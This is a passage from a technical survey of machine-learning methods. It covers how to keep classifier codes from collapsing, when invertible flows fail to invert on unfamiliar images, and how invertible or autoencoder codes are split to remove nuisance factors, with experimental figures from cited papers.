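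Over many blocks, the factors 1 − α and 1 + α multiply, as Liu and colleagues state in a formal bound. With ten blocks and α = 0.1, two inputs that are 3 apart get codes between 3 × 0.9¹⁰ = 1.05 and 3 × 1.1¹⁰ = 7.8 apart. With α = 0.5, the guaranteed range is 0.003 to 173, which is too wide to be of much use. But a small α restricts what the network can learn. Bounding each layer separately can also restrict the network more than intended. In a test by Kinoshita and Toyoizumi, a spectrally normalised network fitted the line y = 50x only when its permitted slope was about 100.

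A third remedy adds a decoder to the classifier and a reconstruction term to its loss, so that the code has to help reconstruct the input as well as predict the label. Postels and colleagues also listed invertible networks as a remedy, but left them out of their experiments because such networks fix the size of the code and are often unstable to train.

### How well the remedies work

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested reconstruction terms and bi-Lipschitz constraints with two methods that estimate a classifier's uncertainty from its codes. In one experiment, they made collapse visible by training encoders on two clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were side by side at the same height, so only the horizontal position mattered for the label. They then passed a grid of other points through each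 encoder. The encoder trained with a reconstruction term still flattened the plane into a single dimension, while the one with residual connections and spectral normalisation largely kept both dimensions.

Most of this benefit came from the residual connections. When Charpentier and colleagues loosened the spectral normalisation, the encoder behaved like one with residual connections alone and still avoided collapse. In their main experiments, they set the normalisation bound to 4 for one method and 5 for the other because these values gave the best validation results. The lower bound derived above requires a factor below 1, so it does not apply to these networks, and any evidence that they are protected from collapse is empirical.

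The failure of the reconstruction term is unsurprising, since it is computed only on training inputs, as in an ordinary autoencoder. In the image experiments, the decoder also used the activations from before the final pooling layer, so the loss did not directly constrain what pooling discarded. The reconstructions of small photographs lacked detail too.

Preventing collapse did not always make unfamiliar images easier to detect. Charpentier and colleagues found that bi-Lipschitz encoders matched or beat the others on digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. These encoders brought no significant gain on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, or on tumour slides from several hospitals. Adding a reconstruction term helped slightly on digits but not on harder data. Better training data helped more clearly. For one of the two methods, pretraining the encoder on ImageNet,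 a much larger collection of photographs, instead of CIFAR-100 raised the average AUROC over five unfamiliar datasets from 0.82 to 0.90. Larger codes also generally improved accuracy, although very large ones could make training unstable and detection worse.

More recent test results are also mixed. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) trained a network on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection raised the AUROC of one detection score, based on disagreement among several classifiers, from 0.544 to 0.628. But another score, computed from the same network's codes without labels, still ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the training classes.

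Jimenez and Katzfuss found that a user may not need to retrain the encoder. They measured collapse by the share of variation in the codes that lies within classes rather than between them, and counted a layer as collapsed if this share fell below 0.2. This measure is only a proxy, because it uses familiar inputs. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation delayed collapse until the final layer, but the network without it also had earlier layers that had not collapsed and still separated the classes well. In the digits-and-clothing test, a ResNet-18 scored 0.99 with or without spectral normalisation. For VGG-16, which has no residual connections, using an intermediate layer raised the score from 0.93 to 1.0.

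Recognising an unfamiliar code also doesn't establish whether the prediction is wrong. Postels and colleagues tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and measured how well each uncertainty score separated correct from incorrect predictions.

| Uncertainty score | AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 | AUROC, simulated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ordinary classifier's predicted probabilities | 0.78 | 0.85 |
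| Ensemble of separately trained networks | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Density of codes, with spectral normalisation | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Density of codes, with a reconstruction term | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Predictions of a distance-sensitive output layer, with spectral normalisation | 0.83 | 0.85 |

In the driving scenes, where the light faded and the rain grew heavier, the density of spectrally normalised codes did slightly worse than chance. The method in the last row also uses spectral normalisation but takes its uncertainty from the predictions. The comparison suggests that the density was the main problem, since it reacts to any unusual feature of an image, whether or not that feature affects the prediction.

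Making the constraints stronger did not reliably help either. On rotated digits, Postels and colleagues found that the reconstruction term was the only remedy whose uncertainty scores clearly improved as it was strengthened, with a rank correlation of 0.96. They suspect that bi-Lipschitz constraints do poorly because they rely on pixel-by-pixel distances between images. For example, brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a Euclidean distance of 2.8. Turning seven black pixels white, which might be enough to change a 1 into a 7, moves it only 2.6. An encoder that preserves these distances would change the code slightly more for the brightening than for the seven-pixel change.

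Keeping such differences can even make a classifier less accurate. Charpentier and colleagues trained on grey digits and tested on coloured ones, made by setting one of the three colour channels to zero. The bi-Lipschitz constraint lowered accuracy on the coloured digits. They suggest that it forces the code to carry colour, and that features irrelevant to the task may introduce spurious correlations. But all the training digits were grey, so colour could not have been correlated with the label. A likelier reason is that the classifier never had to learn to ignore colour. A heavier reconstruction term raised accuracy on the same coloured digits. This fits the second explanation, because an encoder can reconstruct grey images without representing colour.

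## Checking that an invertible network can be inverted on unfamiliar inputs

The proof that an invertible network preserves all information assumes exact arithmetic. But computers usually store a network's numbers in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and round after every operation. If the network shrinks the difference between two inputs below the rounding error, their stored codes become identical and no inverse can recover the difference.

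### How rounding breaks the inverse

Behrmann and colleagues demonstrate the problem with an affine block that leaves x₁ unchanged and replaces x₂ with

0.1 × x₂ + 0.123456789.

In exact arithmetic, subtracting the shift and dividing by 0.1 inverts the block. Suppose we apply the block repeatedly to the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their second numbers are about 0.1235 and 0.2235 after one block, and 0.13716 and 0.13726 after four. Each block divides the gap by ten, so after n blocks it is 10⁻ⁿ. But neighbouring 32-bit numbers near 0.137 are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so after eight or nine blocks, depending on the rounding, both inputs have the same stored code. With 64-bit numbers this takes about seventeen blocks.

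The inverse multiplies any error by ten at each block, so a rounding error of 5 × 10⁻⁹ in the code becomes an error of 5 in x₂ after nine inverse blocks. Behrmann and colleagues call this an exploding inverse. Additive blocks with the same shift avoid it, because the gap between the two inputs stays at 1 however many blocks we stack.

For a real network, the singular values of its Jacobian measure the same effect. They are the factors by which the network stretches or shrinks small input changes in different directions. In the example they are 1 and 10⁻ⁿ, so the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 10ⁿ.

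Behrmann and colleagues also proved that additive and affine blocks have different bounds on how much they can stretch distances. For all inputs, an additive block and its inverse each stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, where L is the largest factor by which the shift function can stretch a distance. An affine block whose scale varies with the input has only local bounds, which apply within a limited region and are larger than those of an additive block with the same shift function.

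The affine layer from the first worked example, whose scale was 2^b, shows why this matters for unfamiliar inputs. If b stays between −3 and 3 on the training data, the layer shrinks values there by at most a factor of 8. An unfamiliar input with b = −30 makes it shrink them by a factor of about a billion. The output also changes faster with b when the number being scaled is larger, and that number has no upper limit.

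Additive blocks can still be unsafe because their bounds multiply. With L = 1, the bound for 48 blocks is 2⁴⁸, or about 3 × 10¹⁴. Real networks rarely come near this worst case, so the theorem is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting errors.

### Why likelihood training protects mainly familiar inputs

Training a flow by maximum likelihood discourages exploding inverses. The determinant term in the log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of the singular values, so a singular value near zero greatly lowers the log-likelihood. Shrinking x₂ by a factor of 10⁹, as nine of the blocks above do, lowers this term by 20.7 nats per input. If x₂ has mean 0 and variance 1, the smaller codes raise the log of the code density by only about half a nat. The code density is also lower for large codes, which limits stretching.

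However, the training data do not determine the scales around unfamiliar inputs, so the loss does not keep those scales away from zero.

Behrmann and colleagues trained flows on a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern inside a square, using large networks of 100 blocks to make failures easier to see. Both of their affine flows became unstable outside the square. A Residual Flow, built from the invertible blocks x + g(x) described earlier, stayed stable.

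### Results on unfamiliar images

The main evidence comes from two flows pretrained on CIFAR-10: a Residual Flow and Glow, which combines affine coupling blocks with layers that mix the image's channels. Behrmann and colleagues encoded 10,000 images from each of several other datasets, inverted the codes and compared the results with the originals. Some reconstructions contained infinite values.

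| Images | Glow: share with infinite error | Glow: mean error on the rest | Residual Flow: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0% | 0.000063 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.000055 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Random noise (three kinds) | 100% | none left | 0.002 to 0.017 |

The Residual Flow produced no infinite errors on any dataset. Glow produced them on ordinary photographs as well as on noise, and its finite errors on textures, Places and tinyImageNet averaged more than a thousand times those on CIFAR-10. A good result on familiar data therefore doesn't show that the inverse will work after a shift. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't predict failure either, since Glow reconstructed house numbers slightly better than data like its training set.

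On familiar images, Glow's inverse was about 460 times more accurate than the Residual Flow's. A Residual Flow has no formula for its inverse, so it approximates it in repeated steps, and stopping early leaves an error. In a separate test on photographs of faces, the Residual Flow's visible errors disappeared when Behrmann and colleagues ran more steps.

Testing a sample of images can also miss failures. Image flows are usually trained with a little random noise added to each pixel, which turns whole-number values into continuous ones. Behrmann and colleagues searched within this noise range for versions of a face image that the flow would reconstruct badly. They found some that looked identical to the original but made the inverse of an affine flow fail completely. These inputs were as likely under the training distribution as the original, so training with the likelihood loss had not fully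 prevented inversion failures, even on familiar inputs.

### Recent transformer flows

Newer flows often use transformers. TarFlow cuts an image into a sequence of patches, and a transformer computes the scale and shift for each patch from the patches before it. Inverting TarFlow still requires undoing those scales, so very small scales could cause the same problem, although Behrmann and colleagues did not analyse flows of this type.

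In *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025) encoded real images with TarFlow and inverted the codes. The reconstructions looked the same as the originals, with a mean squared error of 0.00636 on CIFAR-10, 0.00313 on CIFAR-100 and 0.00122 on photographs of animal faces. These figures include both approximation error and rounding error because they used a fast approximate inverse. They tested each model only on the kind of images it was trained on.

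In *Normalizing Flow Maps*, Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) trained some transformer flows by likelihood and others by regression, in which the network learns to match target values and no determinant term discourages shrinking. The regression-trained flows could lose their inverse in practice. For CIFAR-10, the researchers recovered it by adding noise to the training images, reducing that noise to zero over the first 300 epochs, and using 64-bit arithmetic after training. A training schedule that used less compute produced better images but a network that they could not invert numerically. This fits the explanation that the likelihood loss helps to stabilise the inverse, but it is not a test on unfamiliar images.

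### What a failed inverse means for a classifier

A failed inverse would matter most if it meant the classifier had lost information it needed. We can check this with networks that Behrmann and colleagues trained to classify CIFAR-10. Each had 48 coupling blocks followed by a small output layer, and training them to predict the labels did not encourage a stable inverse.

| Encoder | Test accuracy | Smallest singular value | Reconstruction error |
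|---|---|---|---|
| Affine | 89.07% | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | infinite |
| Affine, with finite-difference penalty | 89.47% | 0.096 | 0.00096 |
| Affine, with small likelihood term | 89.71% | 0.035 | 0.0013 |
| Additive | 89.73% | 0.061 | 0.043 |

Judging by the Jacobian, a change of size 1 in the plain affine network's most compressed direction moves the code by about two trillionths, which is far below 32-bit precision for a code of ordinary size. Although the network was invertible by design, it had in effect discarded part of its input. Its accuracy was still less than one percentage point below that of the stable versions.

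The effect of compression on prediction depends on which direction the network has compressed. In the example with repeated blocks, a label that depends on x₁ is unaffected, while one that depends on x₂ becomes impossible to predict. The direction that the CIFAR-10 classifiers discarded evidently mattered little for the ten classes. But their accuracies were measured on familiar test images, and a direction that is irrelevant for those images may matter after a distribution shift.

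Sometimes the round-trip error comes only from the inverse. *FALCON* (2025) describes a flow whose architecture does not guarantee invertibility but whose loss includes a term that encourages it. Its round-trip error was about 10⁻². A second network, trained to run the flow backwards, recovered the inputs to within about 10⁻⁴, so the flow had preserved much more information about the inputs than its original inverse could recover.

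Averages over many samples can also stay accurate despite large numerical errors. *Embracing the chaos* (2023) studied flows in which rounding errors grew exponentially and reached the scale of the target distribution in fewer than 100 transformations. The samples and density estimates still looked reasonable. This is only partly reassuring for an encoder, because a classifier uses each input's code rather than the overall distribution.

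A successful round trip can show that two inputs have different codes, but not that the codes are far apart. The same is true of an accurate reconstruction by an autoencoder. After four of the repeated blocks, the inverse recovers x₂ to about three decimal places or better, even though the codes of (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ by only 0.0001.

### Running the check

The first step is to encode a sample of the shifted data and check the codes for infinite or undefined values. A classifier cannot use codes with such values, but a finite code may still be useful even if inverting it overflows.

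We then invert the codes and record the error for each input, with held-out familiar data for comparison. The average can hide a small group of complete failures, so it helps to also report the share of failures and the largest errors. For ordinary 8-bit images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, a natural threshold is an error of about 0.002. Neighbouring pixel values are 1/255 apart, so if every pixel is off by less than this threshold, rounding recovers the original image exactly. Any two different images that pass this test must have different stored codes.

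The test should use the same precision as the deployed encoder. If inversion fails, repeating the test in 64 bits shows whether rounding is the cause, but a good 64-bit result doesn't help a classifier that receives 32-bit codes. Flows that approximate their inverse also need a second run with more steps, to check whether the approximation is causing the error.

If the errors are large, the singular values of the network's Jacobian show where it is losing precision. Behrmann and colleagues built the Jacobian by computing the gradient of each output number, then decomposed it to get the singular values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so this takes 3,072 gradient computations per image and is practical only for a small sample. That sample should include shifted images, because the singular values vary from input to input.

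The smallest singular value is more useful here than the condition number, which can also be high because the network stretches some direction a lot. Each singular value comes with a direction in input space, which we can display as an image. Losing information along the most compressed direction may be harmless if that direction looks like fine pixel noise, but it probably isn't if the direction changes the shape of a digit.

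### Fixes and their costs

The simplest fix is to replace affine blocks with additive ones. In flows that Behrmann and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the training loss only from 3.27 to 3.29 bits per dimension. But other layers can also make the inverse inaccurate. Replacing the learned channel-mixing layers in an additive classifier with fixed shuffles reduced its reconstruction error from 0.043 to 0.00011, but also lowered its accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Additive flows also developed exploding inverses when trained with only an adversarial loss.

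Restricting the scale keeps more of the affine block's flexibility. Behrmann and colleagues limited it to values between 0.5 and 1, so nine successive scalings can shrink a number by at most a factor of 512, compared with a billion in the earlier example. This made the flows more stable and slightly improved the training loss, to 3.25 bits per dimension. But their search on photographs of faces still found inputs on which the inverse failed.

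Kehrenberg and colleagues used a similar restriction. Their scale was σ(·) + 0.5, where σ is the logistic function, so it always lay between 0.5 and 1.5. They report that this "greatly improved the stability" of the affine layers, but give no figures. Their coloured-digit network had 48 steps. If about half of these rescale any given number, the scales alone could still shrink it by a factor of 2²⁴, about 17 million. The network probably shrank numbers far less than this on the digits, since the example images still showed recognisable digits when they set the removed part of the code to zero and inverted the network.

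Lipschitz-constrained blocks, such as those of the Residual Flow, have the best record on unfamiliar images, but their inverse is slower and approximate, and they limit what the network can learn. As with other residual networks, the guaranteed bounds become very loose over many blocks. In the flow for faces, where g could stretch distances by a factor of up to 0.98, the bound on how much the inverse of 48 blocks can magnify an error exceeds 10⁸¹. The main reason to use these blocks is therefore their performance in the tests.

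For an existing architecture, a finite-difference penalty can stabilise the inverse. It moves an input x a small distance ε in a random direction v, where v has length 1, and adds

‖F(x) − F(x + εv)‖ / ε

to the loss, with a corresponding term for the inverse. Penalising stretching in the inverse prevents excessive shrinking in the network itself. Applying the penalty at every training step made training 3.04 times as slow, but applying it every tenth step worked about as well and took only 1.26 times as long.

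A small likelihood term has a similar effect and adds almost no computation, because the determinant is easy to compute in coupling networks. Its weight must be chosen carefully, since raising it from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ lowered the accuracy of the affine classifier above from 89.71% to 83.28%.

Both penalties act only near the training inputs used to compute them. They are adequate if the inverse only has to work on familiar data, but they guarantee nothing after a shift. Neither requires labels, so a user with unlabelled data from the new setting could also compute the penalty on that data, then repeat the round-trip test on images held out from it.

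## Choosing which part of an invertible code to keep

An invertible code preserves the nuisance factor along with everything else, so Kehrenberg and colleagues split it into two parts,

z = [z_u, z_b],

and give the classifier only the kept part, z_u. The removed part, z_b, should absorb the nuisance factor. Dropping z_b is a projection, which is many-to-one, so different inputs can share a kept part even though they never share a full code.

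The two-layer network from the first worked example turned the input (2, −3) into the code (7, 1). Suppose we keep only the second number, 1. The second number always equals x₂ + x₁², so it is the same for every input on the curve x₂ = 1 − x₁², including (0, 1), (1, 0) and (3, −8).

Null-sampling turns a kept part back into an input. It sets the removed part to zero and runs the network backwards:

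x_u = f⁻¹([z_u, 0]).

In the example, the code becomes (0, 1). Inverting the affine layer gives (0 − 3) / 2 = −1.5, and inverting the additive layer gives 1 − (−1.5)² = −1.25. The null-sample is therefore (−1.5, −1.25). It is also on the curve, and every input on the curve has this same null-sample. Zero is a natural choice because likelihood training pushes each number in the code towards a mean of zero.

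With images, null-sampling produces a picture that a person can inspect. Setting the kept part, z_u, to zero instead shows what the removed part contains. A null-sample carries exactly the same information as z_u, because encoding it again gives [z_u, 0]. It may therefore look colourless to a person but still contain faint traces of colour that a classifier can use.

### How many inputs share a kept part

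A colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, and so does its invertible code. If we remove ten numbers from the code, the inputs that share the same remaining numbers form a ten-dimensional set, because each choice of the ten missing numbers decodes to a different input.

For photographs of this size, Kehrenberg and colleagues used a variational autoencoder with a code of 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 numbers, according to their appendix. Around a typical input, the inputs that share its code then form a set of at least 11,264 dimensions. The main text gives the code size as 256, which would raise this minimum to 12,032. With either code size, both encoders give the classifier a many-to-one code, and they differ only in how many dimensions they discard.

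This difference in degree is large, but the number of lost dimensions doesn't measure how much useful information is lost. Ten 32-bit numbers can hold 320 bits, while the class of a digit takes less than four. Losing even one dimension can cause errors. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that decides which of two concentric spheres a point lies on by measuring its distance from the centre using every coordinate except the last. It can classify ordinary test points perfectly. But if the spheres have radii 1 and 10, and a point on the inner one has a last coordinate of 0.1, changing that coordinate to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's answer.

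Likelihood training doesn't keep useful information out of the part we remove, either. The standard normal density depends only on a code's distance from the origin, and rotations preserve distance and volume, so rotating all the codes leaves the likelihood of every input unchanged. Suppose one network codes colour as c and shape as h. Another network could output (c + h)/√2 and (c − h)/√2 with the same likelihood. If we removed either number, the remaining one would mix colour and shape, and we could recover neither exactly. Something other than the likelihood therefore has to determine what goes into each part.

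### The size of the removed part

Kehrenberg and colleagues train a second network, an adversary, to predict the nuisance factor from the kept part of the code, and at the same time train the encoder to make these predictions fail. Because the encoder is invertible, it can't delete the nuisance information and has to move it into the removed part, which must be large enough to hold it.

They tested several sizes on photographs of faces, with gender as the nuisance factor. The fairness gap in the table is the difference between the shares of men and women who receive positive predictions, and is ideally zero.

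| Numbers removed | Accuracy | Fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Removing one or three numbers seems to have achieved almost nothing, since an ordinary classifier given the raw images scored 0.61 with a gap of 0.63 when smiling was the label. Removing 50 numbers was much worse than removing ten, even though 50 is only 0.4% of the code. The larger removed part probably contained some of the information about the label. The classifier may then have relied more on the remaining traces of gender, which would explain why the fairness gap also grew.

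Sizes five and ten gave nearly identical results, but going from five to three lowered accuracy by 24 percentage points. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that the method is not overly sensitive to the size. The table gives one figure per size and no measure of spread, and a user would still need to tune the size for each new dataset.

The representative set has no labels y, so the user can't choose the size of the removed part by accuracy. Kehrenberg and colleagues start with a guess at the size and train the encoder until the adversary's loss levels off. They then train a classifier to predict the nuisance factor and test it on held-out data from the representative set. If the classifier does better than chance, they enlarge the removed part. If it doesn't, the size may be right or too large, so they try nearby values and reduce it where possible.

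The rule makes sense only if this classifier takes the kept part as input, although they describe it as taking the removed part. The nuisance factor is supposed to be predictable from the removed part, so a good prediction from that part would be no reason to enlarge it.

### How adversarial removal goes wrong

The adversary's failure shows only that one network, at one point in its training, couldn't find the nuisance factor. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that the encoder may learn to make the adversary fail without removing the information, for example by changing how the code represents it. Training can also cycle, with the encoder changing the representation each time the adversary adapts to it. Training the adversary fully before each encoder update can make training more stable but doesn't rule out these cycles.

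Training the removed part to predict the nuisance factor would avoid the contest, but the kept part could still contain information about that factor. A face has many signs of gender, so the removed part might predict gender perfectly from a beard while the kept part still contains the hairstyle.

Kehrenberg and colleagues instead used several adversaries at once, five for the digits and ten for the faces, and reset each one at random during training. Evidence from text suggests that such measures help but may not be enough. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained an encoder to predict the sentiment of tweets while training an adversary to predict the author's race. The dataset's race labels were inferred from wording and location. After 50 epochs the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 50% for chance. They then froze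 the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. Its accuracy was 56.0% on the same data and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

A classifier had reached 64.5% accuracy without an adversary, so the method had removed part of the information. Five adversaries lowered the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the encoder failed to learn the sentiment task at all. Elazar and Goldberg also tried resetting the adversary at intervals, but this did not improve on their other methods.

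More recent work has found the same problem. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), the adversary's predictions became less correlated with the attribute during training, yet a classifier trained afterwards could still recover it. *FairNVT* (2026) gives a vision transformer separate pathways for the task and the sensitive attribute, and reports that the task pathway still carries some sensitive information. Enlarging the attacking classifier from three to ten hidden layers raised its accuracy by only about 1%, so a moderately sized one may be enough for this check. Training it from scratch on the frozen kept part matters more than its size.

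Removal can also discard too much. In the null-samples of faces, removing gender often changed makeup, hair length and skin tone, and sometimes removed glasses. These features are correlated with gender in the photographs, and the encoder can't distinguish them from gender using the label alone. A classifier trained on the kept part to detect one of these features might therefore lack the information it needs. Null-sampling is most useful for spotting this kind of error, since a person can see that the glasses are missing.

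### What a classifier leaves in the removed part

Jacobsen and colleagues used a network whose whole code they could invert to study how much an ordinary classifier leaves out. The part they keep is the first numbers of the code, which are the class scores, or logits, one per class. The network predicts the class with the highest score. It also computes the rest of the code but doesn't use it for the prediction. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for a ResNet-18 and 24.7% for a ResNet-50, so the design is reasonably competitive.

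They took the class scores of one image, combined them with the removed part of another image's code, and inverted the result. The new image looked like the one that supplied the removed part but had exactly the class scores of the other. On ImageNet, all 1,000 predicted probabilities stayed the same while the content of the picture changed completely. This worked for almost any pair of images, and also on handwritten digits.

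A standard ResNet has the same problem. Jacobsen and colleagues adjusted the pixels of one image by gradient descent until its class scores approximately matched those of another. The content of the adjusted image could still be quite different from what the scores indicated. Such images are easier to find with an invertible network, because one pass through its inverse gives an exact answer, while the ResNet needs thousands of gradient steps.

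They trace the failure to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It rewards class scores that predict the label, but once a few features are enough for that, using more lowers the loss only a little. For the digits, a new classifier trained on the removed part, which the network had ignored, had a test error of 0.34%, slightly better than the 0.39% of the original class scores.

Their remedy, the independence cross-entropy loss, trains a second classifier to predict the label from the removed part and trains the encoder to make it fail:

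loss = −log p(y | z_u) + log q(y | z_b).

Here p is the probability that the class scores give to the correct label, and q is the probability that the second classifier gives to it. The encoder minimises the loss, while the second classifier maximises it. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term, which stabilises training and encourages the two parts to be independent. This loss requires the label y, while the adversary of Kehrenberg and colleagues requires the nuisance factor s. Unlike that adversary, this loss moves everything that predicts the label into the kept part, including any nuisance factor that is correlated with the label in training.

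After training with this loss, the digit classifier's test error was 0.38%, and swapping removed parts between images changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that the removed part had lost most of its label information. But a new classifier trained on that part had an error of only 27.7%, compared with about 90% for guessing among ten digits. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, the removed part still held at least 1.6 of the roughly 3.3 bits needed to specify a digit.

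#### When the kept part is sufficient after a shift

Jacobsen and colleagues also prove a theorem about distribution shift. It requires that the removed part contain no information about the label in the training data, and makes two assumptions about the shift:

1. The removed part doesn't become more informative about the label.
2. After the shift, knowing the removed part doesn't make the kept part more informative about the label, so I(y; z_u | z_b) ≤ I(y; z_u).

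The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_b) + I(y; z_u | z_b).

By the first assumption, I(y; z_b) is still zero after the shift, so all the information about the label is in the last term. By the second assumption, that term is at most I(y; z_u). The kept part can't contain more information about the label than the shifted input does, so it contains exactly as much. The theorem as stated equates this with the information in the *training* inputs, but the proof doesn't establish that. If the shift blurs the images, for example, some of that information may be lost before the images reach the encoder.

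The first assumption fails if a property that was irrelevant in training later becomes useful. Suppose ink colour was random in the training data but indicates the class in later data. An encoder could have met the training condition while putting colour in the removed part, in which case the classifier could not use it.

The second assumption can fail. Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that if the removed part contains no information about the label, the kept part must contain some. But suppose each part is an independent random bit and the label is 1 when the bits differ. The two bits together determine the label, but neither alone gives any information about it. Checking the removed part for label information would therefore not reveal that the kept part is useless.

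#### Digits with planted shortcuts

Jacobsen and colleagues tested their loss on handwritten digits with planted shortcuts. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left edge of each training image indicated the class, and the test images didn't have this pixel. In the other, each class had its own type of background texture in training, but the test images paired digits and textures at random. All the networks had error rates of about 0.5% or less before the shift.

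| Network and loss | Error without the pixel | Error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| Fully invertible, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Fully invertible, independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper reports improvements of up to 38 percentage points, but this compares the new loss in an invertible network with the old loss in a ResNet. A fairer comparison keeps the invertible architecture and changes the loss, which still lowered the error substantially, by 22 points in the pixel test and 14 in the texture test.

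Even so, the best network got most of the digits with random textures wrong. The theorem concerns the information in the kept part, while these error rates depend on a fixed rule that picks the highest class score. In training, texture and shape always agreed, so the loss did not train the network to rely on shape when the two conflict. This may be why the texture test was harder than the pixel test, where the shortcut was absent and so did not indicate a wrong class.

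### Autoencoders with a nuisance code

An autoencoder's code can also be split, but the VAE in the 2020 experiments had no removed part, and its decoder received the nuisance label directly. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a simple label can't describe everything about how gender affects a face, so for the decoder to reconstruct the image well, the encoder has to put the missing details into the code that the classifier reads. They considered giving the autoencoder a removed part, but judged an invertible network better.

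Two years later, the same group did use an autoencoder with a two-part code, in *Addressing Missing Sources with Adversarial Support-Matching* (Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues, 2022). They trained a decoder on both parts together, so that the kept part would not have to store the nuisance factor for reconstruction. They used unlabelled data resembling the deployment data to learn what to ignore. In one test, the labelled training data contained green twos, purple twos and green fours, but no purple fours. Ordinary classifiers did no better than chance on purple digits, while the new method's accuracy on its worse colour stayed around 95% or higher when it used clustering to balance the unlabelled data. Without balanced classes in training, the label could still end up in the part of the code meant for colour.

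Jeong, Yu and colleagues, in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* (2023), developed a similar idea for larger image classifiers. Their encoder outputs a kept part, which predicts the label, and a nuisance code, which holds whatever else the decoder needs to reconstruct the image. The loss has four main terms:

- a label-prediction loss on the kept part, with a small KL penalty like that of a VAE
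- a reconstruction loss on both parts together
- an adversarial loss that discourages label information in the nuisance code
- another adversarial loss that pushes the two parts towards independent standard normal distributions.

The last layers of a classifier have usually lost much of the fine detail needed for reconstruction, so in convolutional networks Jeong and colleagues compute both parts from the means and variances of the features at several layers. In this version, the nuisance code has 128 numbers.

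They tested the method on photographs corrupted by 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and other damage at five levels of severity, and on artistic versions of ImageNet objects. The table gives error rates for small vision transformers.

| Test images | Ordinary training | With nuisance code |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uncorrupted | 6.08% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-10, all corruptions | 16.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, most severe corruptions | 26.5% | 19.5% |
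| CIFAR-100, all corruptions | 41.3% | 35.8% |
| ImageNet, original photographs | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet, artistic renditions | 70.3% | 67.1% |
| ImageNet, sketches | 80.3% | 77.7% |

The gains on ImageNet were smaller, but accuracy on the original photographs did not fall. In a test closer to the planted textures, where objects appeared against random backgrounds, accuracy rose from 77.8% to 80.5%. The codes were also more robust to small, deliberately chosen perturbations. With a standard procedure that averages predictions over noisy copies of an image, 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images were guaranteed a correct answer under any perturbation within a distance of 0.1, compared with 39.6% for a similar method without a nuisance code.

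The benefit depended on the architecture and the type of shift. With a ResNet-18, Jeong and colleagues found that the average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 26.1% to 23.3%, but the error on uncorrupted images rose from 5.71% to 7.07%. On corrupted handwritten digits, the average error fell from 34.5% to 29.8%, but the error on images with added stripes rose from 76.6% to 82.0%.

Removing only the main reconstruction loss from the ResNet-18 version raised the error on corrupted images from 23.3% to 29.2%, which is worse than ordinary training. Removing only the loss that keeps label information out of the nuisance code raised it to 24.1%. Removing only the independence loss lowered it to 22.4%, but the generated images were worse. Most of the robustness therefore seems to have come from making the encoder preserve enough information to reconstruct the image.

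Jeong and colleagues justify the design with a lemma that the kept part retains all the label information if the two parts determine the input, the nuisance code is independent of the label, and the two parts are independent of each other. The example with two random bits meets all three conditions, but its kept part contains no label information. The lemma needs a stronger condition, such as the nuisance code being independent of the label and the kept part *jointly*. The error in the lemma doesn't undermine the experimental results.

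The nuisance code can also help detect unfamiliar inputs. Training pulls it towards a standard normal distribution, so an unusually long nuisance code suggests that the input is unfamiliar. When Jeong and colleagues added its length to a score based on the predicted probabilities, the AUROC for telling texture images from familiar objects rose from 0.75 to 0.89. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the CIFAR-10 training images, the AUROC stayed at 0.86.

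None of these experiments compares the split autoencoder with an invertible network of similar size. Jeong and colleagues argue that their design is easier to scale because it has a compact code and can use standard encoders. They acknowledge that it is meant to invert only images like those in the training data, so an unfamiliar image can still share both parts of its code with a familiar one.

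## Measuring what a classifier can read from a frozen code after a shift

After choosing which part of a code to give the classifier, a user must still measure how well a classifier can read it on shifted data. A single accuracy figure isn't enough, because a low score may be due to the code or to the classifier. Shi and colleagues separate the two causes by training a second classifier on data from after the shift.

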